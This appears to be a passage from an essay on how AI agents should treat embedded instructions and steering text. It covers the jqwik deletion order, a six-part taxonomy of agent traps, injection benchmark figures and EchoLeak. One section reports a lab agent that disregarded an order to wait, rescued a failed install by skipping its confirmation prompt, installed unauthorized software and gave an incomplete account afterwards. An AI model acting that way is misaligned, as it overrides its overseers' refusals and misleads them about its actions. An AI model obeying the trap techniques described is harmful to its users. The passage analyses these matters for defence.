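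Link had no authority over his users' files, even when they ran agents carelessly. His defenders blame those users, who may well share the blame for a deletion. As the library's owner, he could refuse to support AI users, change the terms for later versions or stop publishing it. Even the milder version 1.10.1 did more than refuse support. A plain notice that AI agents may not use jqwik would have been easier to defend.

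## How should an agent respond to being steered?

An agent that reads a hidden instruction or a forged review usually can't tell who wrote it or whether the author had a grievance. Developers have therefore written rules based mainly on where a text comes from and what could happen if the agent acts on it.

### What developers prescribe

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of treating outside text as information, not as a command. A model is checking comments for spam, and a comment promoting a cryptocurrency tells language models that it is "definitely not spam." A model that took this as a command would let the comment through, but as information it is a good reason to block the comment, since honest commenters rarely address the spam filter.

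A principal can give outside text authority and limit what that authority covers. For example, a company lets its customer service model adapt its style to customers' saved preferences. One customer's preferences include a request for a particular sign-off and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should use the sign-off and refuse the discount. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that users can also give authority implicitly, for instance to a project's instructions for coding agents, provided that following the text fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

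The model should ignore instructions in tool results that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. It should ask the user about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently what it assumed. It should also consider how much the user knows about the source. An AGENTS.md file in the agent's working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

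The agent still has to judge what counts as clearly intended or serious. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar difficulty with vague requests, where an agent must fill in the details while controlling the side effects. Even a source the user has named can be unsafe to follow. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has edited. The instructions are now to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access, so the model should stop and ask.

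That case is easy, because hardly any IT department would want those changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar." He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

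Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names Anthropic, operators and users as principals, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The owner of a website that Claude visits is not one of them.

People who aren't principals still have interests. OpenAI tells its models to prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting instructions. But it forbids them to adopt their own goals, such as enforcing laws or morality. A model may therefore choose the less disruptive of two ways to do a job, but not decide on its own to protect a neighbourhood from traffic.

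### Six kinds of trap

Developers also need to know what traps an agent might encounter. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) defines a trap as content, in a web page or other digital resource, designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent, and sorts traps by the part of the agent's work each targets. The researchers work at Google DeepMind but present the views as their own.

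| Trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a page's code that people can't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording, with no command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a knowledge base the agent consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | Orders to send private data to a stranger |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fake headline that makes trading agents all sell together |
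| Human-in-the-loop | The agent's supervisor | Output that tires a reviewer into approving anything |

Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. The paper, however, describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and it calls one systemic trap mostly hypothetical. That trap splits a command into harmless-looking pieces for several agents to reassemble.

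Franklin and colleagues propose that developers train models on examples of attacks, screen sources before the agent reads them, scan pages for hidden instructions, and suspend an agent that starts behaving oddly. They also propose new web standards that would let sites declare which content they intend for AI, and reputation systems that would score domains by their record. They want clearer law, and standard tests for the many kinds of trap that still lack them.

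Their main legal concern is the "Accountability Gap." If a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, nobody knows how a court would divide liability among the agent's operator, the model's provider and the owner of the website. The owner may not have written the trap, since strangers can post reviews and comments. The same uncertainty would arise if an agent had obeyed jqwik and deleted a programmer's tests.

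Read literally, Franklin and colleagues' definition of a trap covers some protest and enforcement as well as crime. They count fake traffic data that herds drivers into a jam, so Simon Weckert's handcart of phones would qualify. They also count lines that researchers hide in their scientific papers, though they describe these as a kind of "self-defence" against automated reviewing. By the same logic, ICML's hidden phrases and Cloudflare's maze for crawlers are traps. The definition excludes speed bumps because they aren't digital resources, and robots.txt because it doesn't mislead anyone.

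This breadth suits a developer, who wants to know everything that could misdirect an agent, whoever is behind it, but it would be a poor basis for punishment. For regulation, Franklin and colleagues suggest separating content that an agent merely misunderstands from content that a site uses to take control of it. Cloudflare's maze would probably not count as taking control, since it wastes a crawler's time without giving it orders. ICML's prompt and jqwik's deletion order would both count, though only the deletion order threatened anyone's work. Lawmakers would also have to consider who was in charge of the place and what harm followed, which are also among the criteria for legitimate steering.

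### Trouble without an attacker

A university lab's agent installed unauthorized software after a researcher forwarded a thread about it, a case of what Cuadros and Maiga call "ambient persuasion." A filter for traps would probably not have prevented this, because the thread's installation commands were meant for human developers to copy.

The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had conflicting guidelines. It was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking." No rule covered installing software. When the agent first recommended the tool, a second agent that reviewed its work, running on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The researcher agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged the order to stand down.

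After forwarding the thread, the researcher asked the main agent for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem with the lab's setup. He replied "continué," meaning "keep talking." The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started immediately.

The installer prompted for confirmation and the attempt failed, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed the 107 unauthorized components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to set up a login, before the system blocked it from running an administrator command. It stopped when the researcher noticed and told it to.

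The reviewing agent found the computer-wide package about 18 hours later and removed it, but missed the 107 folders and the damaged registry. A forensic review found those only days later. The main agent's unprompted account was also incomplete. The agent reported that the process had failed because a necessary component was missing, and described a breach of its instructions only under structured questioning.

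Cuadros and Maiga suggest that a general encouragement to act outweighed a specific refusal once the thread made the tool seem more attractive. They do not claim that the thread caused the incident, since models often handle conflicting instructions badly without any outside text. Nothing comparable had happened in about two weeks of operation, but that is a short record. One of the two researchers had also built the system and taken part in the incident. Isolating the thread's effect would require repeated runs of the same setup with and without it.

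The practical lessons hold whichever explanation is right. Software should enforce refusals, because an agent can find reasons to ignore a refusal that is only a message. Each increase in the agent's permissions should require new approval. An agent shouldn't treat a confirmation prompt as a technical fault to work around, because the prompt is there to let somebody say no.

### A response for each kind of steering

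OpenAI's rules for outside text mostly concern instructions, but people also steer agents with facts and lies. Each calls for a different response.

An agent should adjust its plans when the facts change. A routing app should use the longer travel time caused by a new speed bump, and a booking agent should use the Birch's lower price. An agent should also plan around barriers rather than break through them. If a website refuses its requests, it can look elsewhere or tell its user, but it shouldn't pose as an ordinary browser, because that would override the owner's decision. Perplexity would reply that people with an account may choose their own software. An agent acting for an account holder has a stronger case than a crawler, but that doesn't justify a disguise.

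An agent should use true signals but allow for the fact that the seller chose which ones to send. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the provider won approval largely by getting the agent to search the user's history for reasons to like its product. An agent is probably harder to steer this way if it takes its criteria from the user's request before reading any listings. It can then look up the same facts about every option, including unflattering ones.

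Checking every claim would take too long, so an agent should focus on claims that could change its decision. The Birch scores 20 with its forged average of 4.5 stars, and the Alder scores 18. The Birch would need a true average of 4.4 to tie, since 20 × 4.4 − 55 − 15 = 18. So the agent only needs to check whether the Birch's true average is above 4.4. If the Birch averages 4.0 on a site that accepts reviews only from paying guests, the agent should book the Alder.

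The second source has to be independent of the first. The vendor Liu and colleagues describe put out 13 posts for one customer within half an hour, and an agent that counted them as 13 confirmations would be worse off than one that read a single post. Some signals leave no time for checking. For example, a driverless car facing a cone has to weigh the harm of stopping unnecessarily against the harm of hitting someone.

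An embedded instruction is evidence of what its author wants. The agent should normally follow it if the author is in charge of the place where it appears, the instruction only limits what the agent does there, and following it does the user little harm. A robots.txt file can meet these conditions, and so can a request that the agent identify itself or wait between page loads. The hidden line on the Birch's page doesn't, because it is meant to control what the agent does for its user.

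This goes further than OpenAI's rules, which give a random web page no trust, but it fits the company's preference for methods that disturb non-users as little as possible. The agent complies here out of consideration for the site's owner, who bears the cost of its visit, so the text needs no authority over the agent. An owner could abuse this courtesy, for example by forbidding agents to compare the site's prices with anyone else's. Such a rule would harm the user a lot and restrict what the agent does beyond the site, so the agent should feel free to compare prices it has properly obtained.

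### When to tell the user, ask or stop

A rough calculation can help an agent decide whether to follow an instruction, ignore it or ask. Let q be the probability that the user would not want the agent to follow it. Let D be the user's loss if the agent follows an unwanted instruction, V the loss if it ignores a wanted one, and A the cost of interrupting the user. The expected costs are then

follow: qD; ignore: (1 − q)V; ask: A.

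The agent picks the option with the smallest expected loss, which roughly reproduces OpenAI's advice. It follows an instruction that the user almost certainly wants and that can do little damage, because qD is small. When D is large and q is uncertain, asking the user usually has the smallest expected loss.

The weak point is q, because an attacker can write text that makes an instruction look routine. For the most damaging actions, a person should decide regardless of the agent's estimate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists payments, data exports, destructive operations, changes to access and any use of credentials. It also recommends using ordinary software to check each action against what the user is authorized to do. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so persuasive text can't change its result.

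If an agent asked the user about everything, its questions would stop protecting the user. OpenAI warns that people who are asked to confirm trivial steps learn to approve automatically, and Franklin and colleagues expect attackers to exploit that habit. For small matters, a line in the final answer is enough. A booking agent could mention that it ignored a hidden instruction on the Birch's page, since the traveller may want to know that before staying there.

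The agent should stop if continuing would exceed what the user agreed to, or if the only way forward is to bypass someone's refusal. OpenAI wants the agent and user to agree in advance on which sub-goals and costs are acceptable and when the agent must check in. The agreement should also include a time limit, after which the agent does nothing until the user confirms a new one.

### A coding agent at work

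Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source project and submit the change. The project's AGENTS.md file requires a template with a test plan, and under its contribution guidelines, AI agents should identify themselves as AI. While the agent is testing its fix, a library prints an order to delete all the tests, as jqwik 1.10.0 did. Or suppose the library prints only that AI agents must not use it, like part of the message in version 1.10.1.

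The table uses invented values, with losses in minutes of the user's time. Asking costs 5 minutes.

| Instruction | q | D | V | Follow | Ignore | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the template | 0.02 | 10 | 60 | 0.2 | 58.8 | Follow |
| Disclose AI use | 0.1 | 20 | 60 | 2 | 54 | Follow |
| Delete the tests | 0.999 | 2,400 | 10 | 2,397.6 | 0.01 | Ignore |
| Stop using the library | 0.7 | 600 | 100 | 420 | 30 | Ask |

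The agent fills in the template because the maintainers control what enters their project and the user wants them to accept the change. It discloses its involvement for the same reasons. If the guidelines also promised a fast track for agents, that wouldn't change either decision, so the agent wouldn't need to check whether the promise was true.

The instruction to delete the tests comes from a library that the user installed but may never have read, and it has nothing to do with the bug. The agent leaves the tests alone, finishes the fix and tells the user about the message, since the user may want to replace the library. The limits on destructive actions would protect the tests even if the agent had misjudged q.

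The ban on AI use is harder to judge. It limits what the agent may do, but on the user's computer rather than the maintainer's, and switching to another library could mean a day of rewriting tests. Some users would want to respect the maintainer's wishes and others would not, so the agent should ask the user. Version 1.10.1's message also told agents to ignore the test results. The agent should not do this, because it might then submit a broken fix.

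The calculation can also give a bad answer because it counts only the user's losses. Suppose the project rejects all AI-written code and the user has told the agent to pose as a person. If the agent discloses that it is an AI, the user loses the whole contribution, so the calculation favors concealment. OpenAI lists deception among the high-risk activities that agents must avoid unless their instructions explicitly authorize them. Under that rule alone, the user could authorize the deception, even though the maintainers are the ones being deceived. A better response is to refuse to submit the change and explain why.

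### How well do current agents resist?

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, the kind that outsiders place in pages and files (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

If that score is the share of attacks the model resists, each attack has a 2.87% chance of success. An attacker who makes 24 independent attempts then has an even chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.9713²⁴ is about 50%. If the model resisted 99.99% of attacks, that chance would be about 0.2%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and might need fewer attempts, while a developer who spots a repeated attack can block the rest.

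Older agents did much worse in the studies that Franklin and colleagues cite. On one 2025 benchmark, simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the agents completed the attacker's whole goal far less often. In simulated banking tasks, injections got agents to leak personal data about 20% of the time. These tests differ too much from OpenAI's to show how fast resistance has improved.

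High scores can also make a model look better than it is when the test is old. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play to find new weaknesses before release.

A resistance score doesn't measure whether an agent still follows helpful text, so a model that ignored every AGENTS.md file and road sign would get a perfect score. In tests by Chang and colleagues, a simple filter blocked helpful text too, while a system that judged each text before planning resisted misleading text better and also followed helpful text more often. Better resistance therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but the extra judgement takes time. Nimase and colleagues' pair of filters for product descriptions wrongly flagged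 10% of ordinary listings, which gives some idea of how much such filters could reduce an agent's usefulness.

A score near 97% is too low for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' pages and can also send out its user's files. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single email could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. An assistant that couldn't send data to outsiders would be much safer from the same email, even if the email fooled it completely.

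### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent that obeyed everyone would serve its user badly. If the Birch and Alder hotels both hid instructions on their pages telling the agent to choose them, the booking might depend on which page it read last. Hotels would have more reason to write such instructions than to cut prices. Outsiders would suffer too, because the Birch could tell every visiting agent to post a bad review of the Alder.

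The opposite mistake, discarding every text meant to influence the agent, is easier to confuse with good security. An agent that did this would discard warnings and project rules along with hidden orders. It would also discard nearly all objections, since people object to change what somebody does. For example, residents might publish a notice saying that app-guided traffic keeps blocking an ambulance station and asking routing agents to use the main road. A filter that checks only for attempts to influence the agent would treat this notice like a petrol station's request to send drivers past its pumps.

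If a developer filtered out written objections, the residents could still slow traffic on the street or put out cones, which would affect the agent whether or not it read their objections. The filter would give people more reason to use methods that also burden their neighbours. It wouldn't make the agent independent either, because other people would still choose many of the facts it finds.

A more sensible agent would treat the notice as a claim about the street. It could check the claim against traffic data, warn the driver that the road may be blocked, and pass the complaint to its developer, all without taking orders from the residents. But if the street is still three minutes faster, an agent that minimizes only its user's travel time will send the driver down it.

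### Fixes above the agent

The most direct remedy is to count the harm to other people in the agent's goal. A routing app could minimize T + λE, where T is the travel time, E is the harm a trip does to other people, measured in equivalent minutes, and λ is the weight the app gives that harm. Suppose the highway takes 20 minutes and the street takes 17 but does residents harm equivalent to 5. With λ at 1, the street scores 22 and the app chooses the highway. The app prefers the street only when λ is below 0.6.

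Google's reported refusal to send drivers onto Fremont's streets to save less than five minutes would work like a fixed five-minute penalty for using them. This is simple, but it treats a quiet lane beside a school like a wide commercial road. Estimating E for each street would be fairer but much harder. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a provider's estimate is most likely to be wrong about people who don't use its service.

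The developer or the law would also have to set the weight λ, because under OpenAI's rules a model can't give itself a mission to help residents. A company that acts alone may lose customers to a rival with faster routes, which is an argument for a rule that binds every provider. The same method would help with the coding agent. It would have much less reason to secretly submit banned code if its goal penalized wasting the maintainers' time.

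Authorities need a way to send agents instructions that strangers can't forge. Closure feeds and geofencing orders already do this for some roads and fleets. Websites could do something similar with signed statements, along the lines of the verification protocols that Franklin and colleagues propose. Each sender's authority should cover only certain matters, in a certain place and for a limited time. A fire chief could then close a street for an evening but couldn't tell a booking agent which hotel to choose.

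A verified message can still be wrong. An attacker can take over an official account, as in OpenAI's wiki example, and a court can void a town's restrictions while the apps are still applying them. Agents should therefore keep checking official messages for signs of error, and someone must be able to withdraw those messages quickly. Franklin and colleagues point out that requiring agents to declare themselves to websites also carries a risk, because a malicious site can then more easily serve them a page that people never see.

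Verified channels mostly help organizations. The residents of one street, or a small hotel that an agent has stopped recommending, need a way to appeal. A provider could give non-users an address for complaints, a deadline for replies, and a reviewer with the power to change the agent's goal or data. Agents could forward the objections they find, so that fifty notices about one street reach that reviewer together.

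People would send false complaints too, just as they send false crash reports. But a reviewer can investigate a complaint before any driver changes route, whereas a false crash report takes effect as soon as an app accepts it. Investigation takes time, and the Idaho dispute over care budgets lasted 14 years without a full remedy. If an appeal about rush-hour traffic is going to take months, it would need an interim measure, such as a temporary penalty on the street.
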